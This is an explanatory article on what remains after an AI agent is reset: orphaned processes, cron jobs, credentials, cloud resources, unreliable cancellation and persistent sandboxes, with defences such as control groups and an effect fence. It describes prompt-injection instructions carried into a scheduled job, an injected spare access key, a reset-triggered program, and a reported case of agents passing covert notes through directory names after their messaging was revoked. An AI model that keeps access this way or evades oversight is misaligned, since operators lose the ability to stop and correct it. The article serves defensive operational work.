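# Revoking credentials and removing processes and cloud resources when an AI agent is reset

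## What is an AI agent reset, and what can it leave behind?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its output can change files, start programs and call online services. Resetting an agent means ending its session so that the next one starts without the text that built up in the old one. The people or organisations that run agents, called operators, often do this. The programs, schedules, passwords and rented machines left by the agent aren't part of that text, and many of them keep working. A leftover is anything an agent created or obtained that can still act, grant access or restart the agent after a reset.

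### The parts of an agent

The word "agent" was vague for years. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) settled on defining an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A language model can't do this alone. It only turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into probabilities for the next token, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ring-0 by Default*. It has no side effects and keeps nothing from one use to the next.

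The harness does the rest. It is the ordinary software that runs the model, passes it text and carries out its requests. In the glossary for its coding agent, Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

The harness sends the model the text so far and a list of available tools. The model makes a tool call by writing a request in a fixed format, for example to run a certain command. If its permission settings allow the command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next request, and this repeats until the task is done. The model never runs commands itself. By the time it reads that a command succeeded, the new program is already on the computer, or the new account already exists at a cloud company.

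The context window is the text that the model can read at one time. It contains the instructions, the conversation, the results of tool calls and any files the agent has opened. In Claude Code, it holds up to one million tokens, according to Anthropic's April 2026 guide *Using Claude Code*.

A reset affects each of these parts differently. The model stays the same, since a session doesn't alter what it learned in training. The harness either keeps running or restarts with the same settings. The context window loses the old conversation. The reset also removes the model's record of past tool calls, but it doesn't undo their effects.

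In Claude Code, the command for this is /clear, also available as /reset. Anthropic's command reference describes it as starting "a new conversation with empty context", and the entry covers only conversations. The harness keeps a transcript of the old conversation on disk, so the user can resume it later. The new context is not completely empty, because at the start of every session the harness loads the project's instruction file and the beginning (up to 200 lines or 25 KB) of an index of notes that the model wrote for itself in earlier sessions.

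What stops when a session ends depends on the system, so an operator can't tell what has stopped just from knowing that the session has ended. Claude Code can run several agents as a team, and *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) lists what disappears when the session stops: the teammates' processes, the coordination data they held in memory, and whatever each of them had only in its context window. The team's task list stays on disk. In *Richard* (2026), a voice assistant for phones, ending a voice session leaves background tasks running, and cancelling a task doesn't undo what it has already written to outside services.

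### Why operators reset agents

Agents are most commonly reset because models get worse as their context fills with old material, an effect developers call context rot. Anthropic advises users to start a new session whenever they start a new task. Errors add to the problem. If an agent has spent an hour on a wrong approach, the record of that work remains in the text the model uses to work out its next step.

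An engineer at Anthropic describes a stronger version of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work too early when it came near what it estimated to be the end of its context window. Compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary, didn't fix the problem, but starting a fresh agent with a written handover did. The problem largely disappeared with the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the engineer removed the resets from that harness. There is therefore less reason to reset an agent merely to keep it performing well, though some reason remains.

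Security is another reason to reset an agent, and one that better models don't remove as easily. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, file or tool result in the hope that the agent will follow them. The model receives the user's request and the hostile text in the same context window, and Li and colleagues argue that it can't reliably tell them apart. The hostile text then stays in the window for every later step, and clearing the window is the simplest way to remove it.

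Agents can also show goal drift, meaning they gradually stop pursuing the goal they were given. The evidence is mixed. In the many-turn conversations tested in *Drift No More?* (2025), drift levelled off, and simple reminders of the goal reduced it. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation, and recent models mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when the experimenters gave these models the context of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and failed to correct course.

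These results suggest that length alone is a poor reason to reset and that contaminated text is a much better one. The inheritance result is also a reason to avoid careless resets, because a handover note or memory file is text from the old agent. The experiment used whole contexts rather than short notes, so how much drift a note can carry is still unknown.

### How a leftover defeats the reset

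In each of these cases, the problem is text in the agent's context window, and the operator expects deleting that text to solve it. This does not work if something outside the window can put the text back.

A scheduled job can carry an old instruction into a new session. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Code Desktop* says a user can set up a recurring task by describing it in any session. The application saves the task's prompt in a file on disk, checks the schedule every minute while it is open, and starts a fresh session with that prompt when the task is due. The task still runs if the user clears the session in which they created it. If the computer is off for a few days, the application looks for runs missed in the last seven days when the computer comes back on, and starts one to catch up.

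Anthropic also offers tasks that run on its own cloud machines while the user's computer is off. In one example Anthropic gives, an outside monitoring tool calls a task's web address when errors pass a threshold, which starts an agent with a stored prompt. OpenClaw, another agent platform, automatically adds "standing orders" to every session.

Whether scheduled jobs survive a reset is a design choice. Claude Code's /loop command also repeats a prompt on a schedule, but its jobs stop firing when the session exits. Recurring jobs expire after seven days, which limits how long a forgotten loop can run. Resuming the session restores most unexpired jobs, and moving it to the background keeps them running. Because Anthropic ships schedulers that behave in opposite ways at a reset, the operator has to know which of them the agent used.

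Other developers' agents share the problem with Anthropic's. Li and colleagues compared five widely used agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and AutoGPT) and found that all of them at least partly support starting programs, running on a schedule and keeping a memory across sessions. They also report that what an agent writes in its notes comes back as instructions in later sessions. Saved transcripts carry a related risk. When the researchers planted a forged entry in a stored session and resumed it, all three agents they tested passed the entry to the model as if the user had typed it.

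Other leftovers don't need a model. A program keeps running and an access key keeps working regardless of what is in any agent's context window. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, raises a worse possibility, in which a program is set to begin a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so the reset itself would trigger the task.

### The sales report

An agent can quickly accumulate processes and credentials. In an invented example, a shop asks an agent to build a nightly sales report. During the morning, the agent starts a web server in the background to preview the page. At 11:40 it obtains a cloud token, a string of characters that the cloud company accepts as proof of permission for one hour. The token will expire before the nightly job runs, so at 11:50 the agent uses it to create a permanent access key for a separate service account, which belongs to a program rather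 than a person.

It also rents a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in the cloud company's data centre. This machine has its own cloud identity, so programs on it can get fresh credentials without using the agent's token or key. The agent creates a storage bucket, a kind of online folder, for the finished reports. It registers a webhook with the outside company that handles the shop's card payments. A webhook is an automatic call from one service to another, and this one reports each new sale to the web server. Finally, the agent schedules a job for 02:00 that opens a new agent session with a saved instruction to build the report.

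At 12:00 the operator resets the agent.

| What it is | Can it act, or only grant access? | Does clearing the context touch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Background web server | Acts: it answers anyone who can reach its address | No |
| 02:00 scheduled job | Acts: it starts a new agent session with the saved instruction | No |
| One-hour cloud token from 11:40 | Only grants access, until 12:40 | Only the copy in the window; the token still works |
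| Permanent access key from 11:50 | Only grants access, with no end date | Only the copy in the window; the key still works |
| Virtual machine with its own cloud identity | Both: it runs programs and can obtain credentials for them | No |
| Storage bucket | Only grants access: anyone its permissions allow can read the reports | No |
| Webhook at the payment company | Acts: it sends data at every sale | No, and its settings are on another company's system |

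Of the seven, only the token will expire on its own, forty minutes after the reset. The operator has lost the most convenient list of the other six. A minute before the noon reset, the agent could have described most of what it had made, but the new session has no text about any of it, so the operator must go back to the transcript or to records kept elsewhere.

Now suppose the operator reset the agent because of a prompt injection. A supplier's spreadsheet contained a hidden line asking for a copy of the customer list, and the agent included that line in the saved instruction for the nightly job. The reset at noon removes the line from the context window, but the job adds it to a new one fourteen hours later, when the key from 11:50 still works.

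Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use "carrier" for any object that can preserve, pass on or exercise authority. Carriers include processes, credentials, timers, webhooks, queued messages, reservations and records of operations waiting to be retried. Closing one carrier may leave others open, so they don't accept the end of a process or the revocation of a token as proof that the work has lost its authority.

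### Accident, task and kept access

Agents leave things behind for different reasons. The web server was left by accident, because the agent needed it for a few minutes and nobody shut it down. The scheduled job, the bucket and the webhook are part of the task, since a nightly report needs something that runs at night, and deleting them would destroy what the shop asked for. An agent may also leave something behind to keep access that the operator means to take away. An injected instruction to create a spare key could cause this even if the model isn't scheming. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports a case in which agents at OpenAI built a new message board out of directory names after the company had revoked their ability to post messages.

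To work for all three origins, a clean-up has to find every leftover before working out what each one is for. The agent may have made the permanent key because the night job needed a credential that lasts longer than an hour, or because it followed an instruction in the spreadsheet. The command and the key would be the same in either case. Asking the agent to tidy up after itself may deal with the forgotten server, but it doesn't protect against an agent that is following someone else's instructions. Searching only for suspicious items would miss the forgotten server, which an intruder can still use.

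Lu takes this approach to coordinated shutdown in tests of AI systems. The test environment keeps its own record of the work each agent starts or delegates, out of the agents' reach. At shutdown, regardless of the agents' motives, a controller uses the record to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules, revoke access and disable any saved instruction that could restart the work. Lu acknowledges that shutdown can only stop what is still under the evaluator's control, so in the shop's case it may not stop the payment company's webhook.

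Unlike Lu's evaluator, an ordinary operator also has to decide which leftovers to keep, because some of them are what the agent was meant to produce. To keep the bucket and the 02:00 job, someone has to read the job's saved instruction and then approve keeping both. The decision should include that person's name so that the next operator doesn't have to guess. A reset is complete when the only leftovers are those a named person has chosen to keep.

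## Why does work continue after an agent is stopped?

The shop's web server kept running after the noon reset because it is a separate program, and by default a program keeps running after the one that started it ends. The 02:00 job is harder to stop because there is no running program to end until 02:00. If a tool call was still in progress at noon, cancelling it may not have prevented its effect.

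### Parents, children and orphans

A process is a running program. Linux and macOS give each process a number and record the number of its parent, the process that started it. In the shop's case, the harness started a shell, which is a program that runs typed commands, and the shell started the web server. The server is the shell's child and the harness's grandchild.

A child process does not automatically end when its parent does. Closing a terminal window usually ends the programs running in it because they receive a hang-up signal, which makes most programs exit. A harness often runs an agent's commands without a terminal, so closing a window does not have this effect on them.

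If the parent simply ends, the kernel (the core of the operating system) leaves the child running and gives it a new parent. The web server is now an orphaned process, which means it is still running after the program that started it has ended. Its new parent is normally process number 1, the first process to start on the machine, which is launchd on macOS and systemd on most Linux systems. Linux also lets another process adopt orphans that descend from it.

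Background services have long been started as orphans on purpose, so an orphan isn't necessarily a fault. But adoption overwrites the old parent's number, so the process list now shows the server under process 1, next to ordinary system services, with no link to the agent. An operator may still be able to connect it to the agent by checking its start time, its command and the folder it runs in.

### What each kind of kill reaches

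Operators usually stop a process by sending it a signal with the kill command. The default signal, SIGTERM, is a request to exit, and the program can finish its work first or ignore it. SIGKILL makes the kernel end the process immediately. The program can't block this signal, but it also can't clean up, which includes stopping its child processes. Force-quitting a harness may therefore leave orphaned processes that a normal exit would have stopped.

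Killing a process leaves its descendants running. If the operator kills a shell, a server started from that shell continues to run. The operator can kill the server directly, but only after finding its process ID. The kernel reuses these IDs, so one from an old log may now belong to another process.

A process group is a set of processes that one signal can reach together. A child starts in its parent's group and stays there after the parent ends, so a signal to the group can still reach an orphaned server. But a program can leave its group. An interactive shell gives each background command a new group, and the setsid command does the same for any program. Agents have a harmless reason to detach programs this way, because a harness may wait for a command to close its output before returning the result, and an ordinary web server can then leave the agent stuck.

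A Linux control group is a set of processes whose memory and processor use the kernel can measure and limit. New processes start in their parent's control group, and detaching with setsid doesn't remove them. Since Linux 5.14, an operator can end every process in a control group by writing "1" to a file named cgroup.kill. This also ends the detached server, provided the harness put the shell in its own control group before the agent ran its first command. A program with enough permission over the control-group files can still move itself to another group, so the agent shouldn't have that permission.

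A process namespace numbers its processes separately, starting at 1. When process 1 ends, the kernel kills every other process in the namespace. Containers use these namespaces, and a process can't move itself out of one.

Neither boundary covers work that an outside service starts for the agent. When an agent uses Docker, a common program for running containers, it normally runs only a small client. Docker's own service starts the container outside the agent's control group and process namespace. macOS has neither, so a harness there must rely mainly on process groups and its own records.

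The table applies when the operator uses SIGKILL and the harness set up the control group or namespace before the agent started work. Cron, in the last column, is a scheduling service that runs outside both the control group and the namespace.

| What the operator ends | Ordinary background server | Server detached with setsid | Container started by an outside Docker service | 02:00 cron entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
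| The shell only | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| The shell's process group | Ends, unless the shell gave it a new group | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| The agent's control group | Ends | Ends | Survives | Survives |
| The agent's process namespace | Ends | Ends | Survives | Survives |

### The web server and the 02:00 job

Suppose the shop's agent detached the web server that morning so it could get on with the report. At noon the harness kills the shell and its process group. The server is no longer in that group, so it keeps its network port open, and the payment company's webhook keeps sending sales to it. The operator can find the server by listing the processes with open ports, then kill it by its process ID. If the harness had used a control group, the operator wouldn't have needed to search.

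None of this stops the 02:00 job. Suppose the agent scheduled it with cron, the standard scheduler on Unix systems. A cron entry is a line of text containing a time and a command. The cron service checks its entries every minute and starts any job that is due as its own child process. Between noon and 02:00, the job is only a line in a file. At 02:00, cron starts a shell, the shell starts the harness, and the harness gives a model the saved instruction. The new agent is not a descendant of the old one, so killing the old agent and all its descendants would not have stopped it.

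Linux also has systemd timers, which use one file to set the time and another to specify the command systemd runs. An agent can create one under the user's own account. It normally works only while the user is logged in, but an administrator can let the user's services run all the time. On macOS, a launch agent (the name is unrelated to AI) is a file that specifies what launchd runs when a user logs in, at set times or continuously. All three kinds of entry stay on disk when the computer restarts.

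To remove the job, the operator has to delete the cron entry, or disable the timer or launch agent. It is safer to do this before killing processes, because the scheduler may otherwise start a new one before the operator reaches the entry. Some entries are also set to keep the program running, so systemd or launchd restarts it after each kill. After disabling the entry, the operator still has to end whatever it has started, since deleting a cron entry doesn't stop a run that has already begun. Destroying the agent's whole sandbox would also remove the entry, but only if the schedule was stored inside it.

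### Defects in local coding agents

Coding agents often run on the user's own computer, where the harness is one of many applications. Users of Cursor and Google Antigravity, two code editors with built-in agents, have posted detailed reports of processes that kept running after their sessions ended.

In *Possible memory leak with test command?*, a user of Cursor 2.2.44, built on 24 December 2025, found that test processes on a Mac kept running after the conversations that started them had ended. The answer on Cursor's forum was that the agent's background terminal processes were known not to shut down properly and that the team was working on a fix. The user got rid of the problem by making the agent use a test command that ran once and exited instead of watching the files for changes. This suggests that the old processes were waiting for the next file change, rather than stuck, and would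 have kept running until someone stopped them.

The user who posted *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes* had a worse case on Windows five months later. Cursor 3.5.17, built on 20 May 2026, was running the agent's commands in WSL, a Linux system inside Windows. Four test processes had run for between 19 and more than 25 hours, each using about 100% of a processor core. They kept running after Cursor closed, and the editor's terminal panel didn't show them. Their new parent was WSL's init process, number 2662, so a search for children of process 1 would have missed them. The commands matched ones from an earlier agent session, including one that killed a process by number and immediately started another test run.

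A reply on behalf of Cursor's team said that the wrapper around the agent's terminal could hang while starting, and that nothing cleaned up the old processes when the agent tried again. The reply suggested switching to an older terminal tool. This should stop the build-up, but it also removes the sandbox that limits what the agent's commands can do. If the agent reads untrusted text, losing the sandbox is a security risk and a more serious problem than the leftover processes.

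The Antigravity reports concern Macs. *[Bug] All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends* describes leftover tool servers, which are helper programs that connect an agent to a database or another service. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Antigravity 1.22.2, built on 2 April 2026, started a set of these servers for each conversation and did not stop them when the conversation ended. After about eleven days, the user counted 1,706 leftover processes from the database server alone.

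That user traced the cause. Antigravity started a shell, the shell started the package manager npm, and npm started the actual server. When the conversation ended, Antigravity's part of the chain exited without signalling the process group, and launchd adopted the remaining processes. The proposed fix was to start each chain in its own process group and signal the whole group when the conversation ends. The user's figures are less reliable than the diagnosis. The search matched any process with the server's name in its command, so it could have counted the shell, npm and the server separately. And 1,706 processes at the stated 65 MB each would need about 111 GB, not the 14.4 GB in the post. But the leak was still large, because the amount of memory the Mac had moved to disk fell by about 28 GB after the user killed all the orphaned processes.

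An undated post about Antigravity 2.3.1, *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, describes a different failure. After a test run printed its final result, Antigravity still listed the task as running, and the stop and cancel buttons did nothing. Processes named "log" kept using the processor until the user force-quit them. The same thing happened with two Google models and one Anthropic model, which suggests the problem is in the harness rather than in any model. The user suspected Antigravity's own logging code but couldn't confirm it. If the user is right, a reset also has to remove processes that the harness started without the agent requesting them.

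All four are defects, and none of the threads records a fix. Cursor acknowledged both of its cases, while Google did not reply in the Antigravity threads. Later versions may behave differently, and anyone can check by starting a long test, ending the conversation and looking at the process list. The posts show that these failures occur, but not how often, because people whose processes end normally have no reason to write about it.

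### Work that is meant to continue

Some harnesses are designed to keep work running. In Claude Code, an ordinary session ends when its terminal closes, but a user can also start a session in the background or move an existing one there. According to Anthropic, a separate supervisor process runs these background sessions after the user closes the terminal. They survive sleep and automatic updates. Shutting down the computer stops them, but the user can resume the saved conversation later.

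When a user has opened a background session in a terminal, typing /exit or pressing Ctrl+C twice on an empty prompt only detaches from the session, which keeps working. The /stop command ends it. Killing the session's process by hand may not, because the supervisor restarts a process that exits unexpectedly. If the user moved the session to the background from an open conversation, the supervisor marks it as stopped instead of restarting it.

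When a background session's process stops or restarts, its background shell commands and most of its background subagents (helper agents) carry over to the next process. The supervisor automatically stops an idle session's process after about an hour, so a web server started by that process can keep running after it ends. Deleting the session ends everything it carried over. The CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_BG_EXIT_HANDOFF setting makes this work stop with the process instead, and administrators can turn off background sessions altogether.

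Claude Code's background sessions are a feature and Cursor's orphaned tests are a bug, but both can leave work running after a reset. Claude Code lists its background sessions and gives the user a command to stop each one, but Cursor's user had to find the tests with Linux tools. Anthropic's description of the intended behaviour does not show that Claude Code is free of similar defects.

### Cancelling is only a request

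The leftover programs described so far run on a machine that the operator controls. A tool call can also be running on a tool server or in another company's agent, where the operator can't kill the process. The harness can only send a message asking for the work to stop.

The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), part of the protocol's 28 July 2026 version, describes how a harness cancels a request to an MCP server. If the server runs on the same machine and communicates through its standard input and output, the harness sends a notice with the request's number. If they communicate over the web, the harness closes the connection on which it was waiting for the answer, and the server must treat this as a cancellation. In both cases the server "should" stop the work and free what it was using, which in a technical standard is a strong recommendation but not a requirement. The server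 may ignore a notice if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished the work or cannot cancel it.

The harness gets no confirmation that a cancelled request has stopped. The server should not send a result after the cancellation, and the harness should ignore any that arrives. This keeps a conversation in order but makes a reset harder. If the operator cancelled while the shop's agent was renting the virtual machine, the tool might still rent it, and the harness would then discard the message containing the machine's name.

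Even a server that follows the recommendation may rely on each tool to stop itself. The Model Context Protocol project's Ruby library passes a cancellation marker to the tool's code, and a long-running tool has to check the marker periodically and exit. The library never ends the tool by force. If the tool never checks, it runs to the end and the library withholds its answer.

Some tool calls take too long for the harness to wait for them. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks Extension*, the server can answer such a call with a task number, which the harness uses to check progress or request cancellation. The server must acknowledge a cancellation request but does not have to stop the work. After the acknowledgement, the task may keep the status "working" or end as "completed". The harness may delete its own record of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation request.

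Deleting that record can leave a harness without the task number and so with no standard way to find the task again, because the extension has no command for listing tasks. Its designers left one out for security, since a server often can't tell which tasks belong to which caller. They recommend storing the numbers on disk so that a harness can pick up its tasks after a crash. An operator could also use the stored numbers during a reset, by reading them before deleting anything and checking each task until it has ended.

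The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent pass a task to another, which may belong to a different organisation. Its cancel operation has similar limits. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a caller that cancels a task should, "if supported", expect "no more task updates", but a lack of updates doesn't prove that the work has stopped. A copy of the specification published by General Intelligence Systems includes an error for tasks that can't be cancelled in their current state. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also doesn't require agents to reveal their tools or internal workings to each other, so the caller may be unable to see what the other agent has started.

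### Effects that arrive after the stop

Cancellation can also fail inside a single harness. Many developers build their harness with an agent framework, a library that supplies the loop, the tool calls and the controls for stopping a run. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks to see whether a tool could still act after the framework reported that the run was over.

The tests used no language model. Khan replaced the agent's steps with plain functions, and each tool only added a line to a log. In the cancellation test, Khan cancelled a run while a tool was working and checked whether the line appeared after the calling program had been notified of the cancellation. In the timeout test, Khan let a deadline pass while the tool was working and checked whether the line appeared after the framework had reported the timeout. Since no model was involved, a late line could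 only come from the way the software ran the tool.

Whether a tool stopped depended heavily on how it waited for slow operations. Some Python tools are asynchronous. They regularly return control to a central loop, which can stop them at those points. Other tools block, keeping control until a slow operation finishes. A framework usually runs a blocking tool in a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the same process, so that everything else can continue. Python has no safe general way to end a thread from outside, so the framework can stop waiting for the thread and report a cancellation while the thread keeps running.

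| Framework | Cancelling a blocking tool | Cancelling an asynchronous tool | Reaching a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Effect arrives late | Tool stops | Effect arrives late |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Effect arrives late | No result | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Effect arrives late | Tool stops | Effect arrives late |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Effect arrives late | Tool stops | Asynchronous tools stop; the framework refuses to set a timeout on a blocking one |
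| CrewAI | Effect arrives late | No result | The caller waits past the deadline and the effect happens |
| LangGraph.js | Does not apply | Effect arrives late | Effect arrives late |

All five Python frameworks let a blocking tool act after cancellation. LangGraph.js let even asynchronous tools do so, because JavaScript gives a framework no way to interrupt an asynchronous operation once it has begun. The timeout results varied more. The Python version of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline from outside, as a developer would have to. OpenAI's framework avoided the problem by refusing a combination it couldn't enforce, which seems better than accepting a deadline that won't hold.

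Khan got the same results in at least three separate environments, so they are unlikely to come from one odd machine. The results show that late effects happen under these conditions, but not how often in real use, and they don't cover agent platforms that run only on their makers' servers. Khan complains that operators read "cancelled" as a guarantee that the frameworks never formally gave, but does not call every case a bug.

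A search of the frameworks' public issue trackers found two direct reports of the same failure from other people. In LangGraph, part of a workflow didn't stop when it received a cancellation, and in LlamaIndex, a step ran to the end after its run had been cancelled or had timed out. Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably. A blocking task still took effect after it was cancelled, while an otherwise identical task that regularly reported back to Temporal received the cancellation and did not take effect. Temporal's documentation warns developers that a task needs to report back in this way to receive a cancellation.

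Late effects may be more serious in a reset than Khan's ranking suggests. Khan ranks them as less serious than some other failures because each involves only the one action already under way. But if that action creates a permanent access key, the key can appear a few seconds after the operator has finished listing the agent's keys. To catch it, the operator would have to wait for all running calls to end and then list the keys again.

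### Putting a fence at the point of effect

The framework can't always stop a tool, so Khan's repair leaves the tool running and blocks its effect. The repair is a fence, a check that sits where actions take effect and refuses any that were authorised by a session that has ended. Khan's program, SoundGate, runs as a separate process outside the framework.

Each agent run has an identifier, and a wrapper surrounds every tool that can make external changes. Before it acts, the wrapper sends SoundGate the run's identifier and a name for the action. SoundGate first checks its list of cancelled runs, and if the run is there, it rejects the request and the wrapper doesn't act. A worker thread can therefore keep computing for an hour after the cancellation, but SoundGate will block it when it tries to send the payment or create the key. In Khan's tests, this blocked the late effects in all six frameworks,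 and the check took about a millisecond per action.

Cancelled runs must stay blocked even if SoundGate fails. SoundGate can write each cancellation to disk before confirming it, and Khan found that it still refused the cancelled runs after a crash and restart. A wrapper that can't reach SoundGate must refuse to act. However, SoundGate can't stop an action it allowed before the cancellation, such as a payment request that has already been sent.

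All of this works only if every action passes through the fence. Khan checked the fence's own logic with formal proofs and exhaustive tests, but these can't show whether a developer wrapped every tool, and the fence has no effect on an unwrapped one. Khan also wrote a program that searches the code for direct calls to known tools, but it misses calls that the code builds while running and calls inside third-party libraries.

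A stronger method uses the operating system. Khan placed the tools in an isolated network where SoundGate was the only address they could reach, and built another version that makes the kernel refuse connections to any other address. A tool without a wrapper then fails with an error the first time it tries to connect elsewhere, which alerts the developer to the missing wrapper. Network rules don't cover files or memory shared with other programs on the same machine, so Khan added kernel rules that block those routes. An operator who leaves one of those routes open is again relying on the wrappers.

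This kind of isolation would also have contained the shop's web server. A child process starts in its parent's network, so the server could have reached only the fence, and the payment company couldn't have reached the server. But cron starts the 02:00 job from outside that network. Even if the job's harness sends every action through SoundGate, SoundGate allows them because the new session has a new run identifier that isn't on the list of cancelled runs.

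To stop the job this way, the harness would have to store the old session's identifier with the job when the agent creates it, and the fence would have to reject any session that descends from a cancelled one. An ordinary cron entry contains only a time and a command, so the harness would need to control how agents create jobs. The operator could then approve the nightly report under a new identifier. Any unapproved job would still start at 02:00, but the fence would reject all its actions.

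## What does destroying a sandbox remove, and what do agent platforms leave?

A sandbox is an isolated container or virtual machine for running an agent's code. If the shop's agent had worked in one, and the web server, the cron service and its 02:00 entry had all been inside it, destroying the sandbox at noon would have ended the server and removed the job, with no need to search for either. The permanent key, the rented machine, the storage bucket and the webhook would have remained, because they exist on other companies' systems.

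Destroying a sandbox thoroughly cleans up what an agent left inside it. But hosted agent platforms often pause the sandbox instead, or keep a copy of its disk.

### Containers, microVMs and virtual machines

A container is a group of ordinary processes with their own files, process numbers and network connections. They share a kernel with everything else on the host, the computer that runs the container. The container's processes are all in one process namespace, so when the first one exits, the kernel kills the rest. Deleting the container then removes the files it wrote to its own disk layer.

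A virtual machine has its own kernel. The program that simulates the machine, called a hypervisor, can stop it and free its memory without relying on the software inside. A micro virtual machine (microVM) works the same way but omits most of the simulated hardware, so it starts in a fraction of a second. This makes it practical to give every agent its own machine and discard it afterwards. Cursor's *Security overview* describes giving each cloud agent a separate machine based on Firecracker, microVM software that Amazon developed.

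Destroying any of these sandboxes ends every process and local schedule inside, even a server the agent detached with setsid. They differ mainly in how hard they are to escape. A flaw in the shared kernel may let a program in a container act on the host, while a program in a virtual machine would also have to break through the hypervisor. Destroying the sandbox doesn't stop a program that has already escaped.

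A container that the agent starts through the host's Docker service runs outside the sandbox, so it survives after the sandbox is destroyed. But in Claude Code on the web, which runs on Anthropic's machines, Docker runs inside the session's virtual machine, so containers that the agent starts there end when the virtual machine does.

### Stop, pause, expire and delete

Stopping a sandbox ends its processes but usually keeps its disk. Pausing it suspends the work to be resumed later, and some platforms save the memory as well as the disk. When a sandbox's timer expires, the platform may stop, pause or delete it. Only deletion removes the sandbox itself, though copies may remain.

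Pausing a machine differs most clearly from deleting it when the platform saves memory. Google Cloud's *Agent-optimized development* describes a setting that suspends an idle cloud workstation and saves its memory, running processes, open files and active agent context. This lets a user pick up where they left off, but it keeps what a reset is meant to remove. If the shop's agent had worked on such a workstation, the web server and the hostile line from the spreadsheet could both have come back when the machine resumed.

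A timeout can also pause a sandbox. In an example from E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes, the sandbox pauses after a 60-minute timeout and resumes automatically when something needs it. An operator who mistook the timeout for a maximum lifetime would expect the sandbox to be gone after an hour.

Idle timers may also never run out. OpenAI's Agents API can delete a hosted sandbox after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals. OpenAI sends these signals to connected sandboxes even between turns, so an unused sandbox can last longer than an hour. Google Cloud lets agents run a keep-alive script while they work. An operator who wants a firm limit needs a timer that the agent can't extend.

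In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a command that reaches its time limit normally moves to the background, where it can run for up to 30 more minutes by default.

Deleting a sandbox can take more than one request. In OpenAI's Agents API, the operator requests cleanup of a sandbox by deleting its session. The request can fail with error 409 if setup or execution is still finishing, and OpenAI tells developers to wait and try again. A reset script that sends one request and doesn't check the response may leave the sandbox running.

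Archiving an agent in Cursor only hides it from the dashboard. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Ability to permanently delete cloud-agents, chat, history (not archive)* says that the web interface has no permanent delete button and that users have to send the request through Cursor's API. Deleting an agent this way removes its transcript and saved output files, but not snapshots of the machine's disk.

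### The conversation can outlive the machine

Clearing an agent's context leaves its processes running, whereas destroying its sandbox can end the processes but leave the conversation stored on the platform.

In the Cursor forum thread *Cloud Agent running for >1 hour just disappeared*, the user durden complained that a machine had vanished during a session, along with logs and output files. According to the reply, Cursor had lost the machine, built a new one from a saved snapshot, and restored the conversation. Cursor runs its agent loop on Temporal, the system for long jobs that Khan tested, and the loop can continue for days or weeks while the machines under it hibernate and resume.

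Claude Code on the web also keeps the conversation separate from the machine. After a few minutes without activity, the session's machine pauses with its files saved, and Anthropic may later reclaim it. If the user then reopens the session, Anthropic provides a fresh machine and restores the conversation. The session's shell commands, helper agents and schedules don't restart automatically, but Claude Code shows the model which commands stopped, and the user can ask the model to run them again.

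Claude Code also restores its record of MCP tasks still running through a connector, a link to an outside service. Those tasks run outside the machine, so losing the machine doesn't stop them.

To remove a prompt injection, the operator has to start a new conversation as well as a new machine, because continuing the old conversation would put the hostile text back into the context window.

### Volumes, snapshots and caches

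A volume is storage that a sandbox uses but that exists separately from it, like an external drive. Deleting the sandbox disconnects the volume without erasing it. The volume holds no running processes, but the next sandbox that uses it may automatically run a file stored there, such as a shell startup script. Railway, a hosting company, gives its cloud agents machines that keep their disks between runs, which preserves the user's work along with anything else the agent wrote.

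A snapshot is a copy of a machine at one moment. If it includes memory, resuming it continues the old processes and brings back any credentials they held. A disk snapshot includes only files, so something has to start the programs again.

Cursor keeps disk snapshots until 90 days pass without use. Each start or resume extends the period, so a snapshot used once a month never expires. Customers can't delete a snapshot on demand. If the shop's agent had saved its permanent key in a file on such a disk, a copy could remain in Cursor's storage for months. The operator would have to revoke the key because they couldn't delete every copy.

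Platforms also prepare a disk in advance so that new agents start faster. Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* describes a Build, a saved disk on which Cursor has already installed the project's software. A Build doesn't preserve running processes or exported shell variables, but Cursor runs the configured startup commands each time an agent starts, so a background server can reappear. A snapshot can also include files of passwords and keys, such as .env.local, making them available to later agents.

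Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar cache for its cloud tasks. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* says that Codex copies the project's code, runs a setup script and then caches the container's state for up to 12 hours. In business accounts, everyone with access to the environment shares the cache. Since Codex caches the state before the agent starts work, anything the agent leaves behind shouldn't reach other people's tasks. But anything harmful that the setup script installs would reach all of them. The cache also speeds up follow-up requests, but OpenAI doesn't explain what a follow-up inherits from the earlier task. The "Reset cache" button discards the cached state for everyone who shares it.

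Claude Code's cloud cache comes from the setup script too, and it lasts about seven days. Packages the agent installs during a session don't carry over to other sessions.

The code repository is an easier route from one sandbox to the next. It stores a project's files and their history, and a fresh machine starts by copying it. Claude Code can run commands from a settings file in the repository whenever a session starts. If an agent added a command to that file, the command would run in every later session that copied the changed file. This applies to ordinary cloud sessions with one repository, but Claude Code ignores these commands in some other kinds of session.

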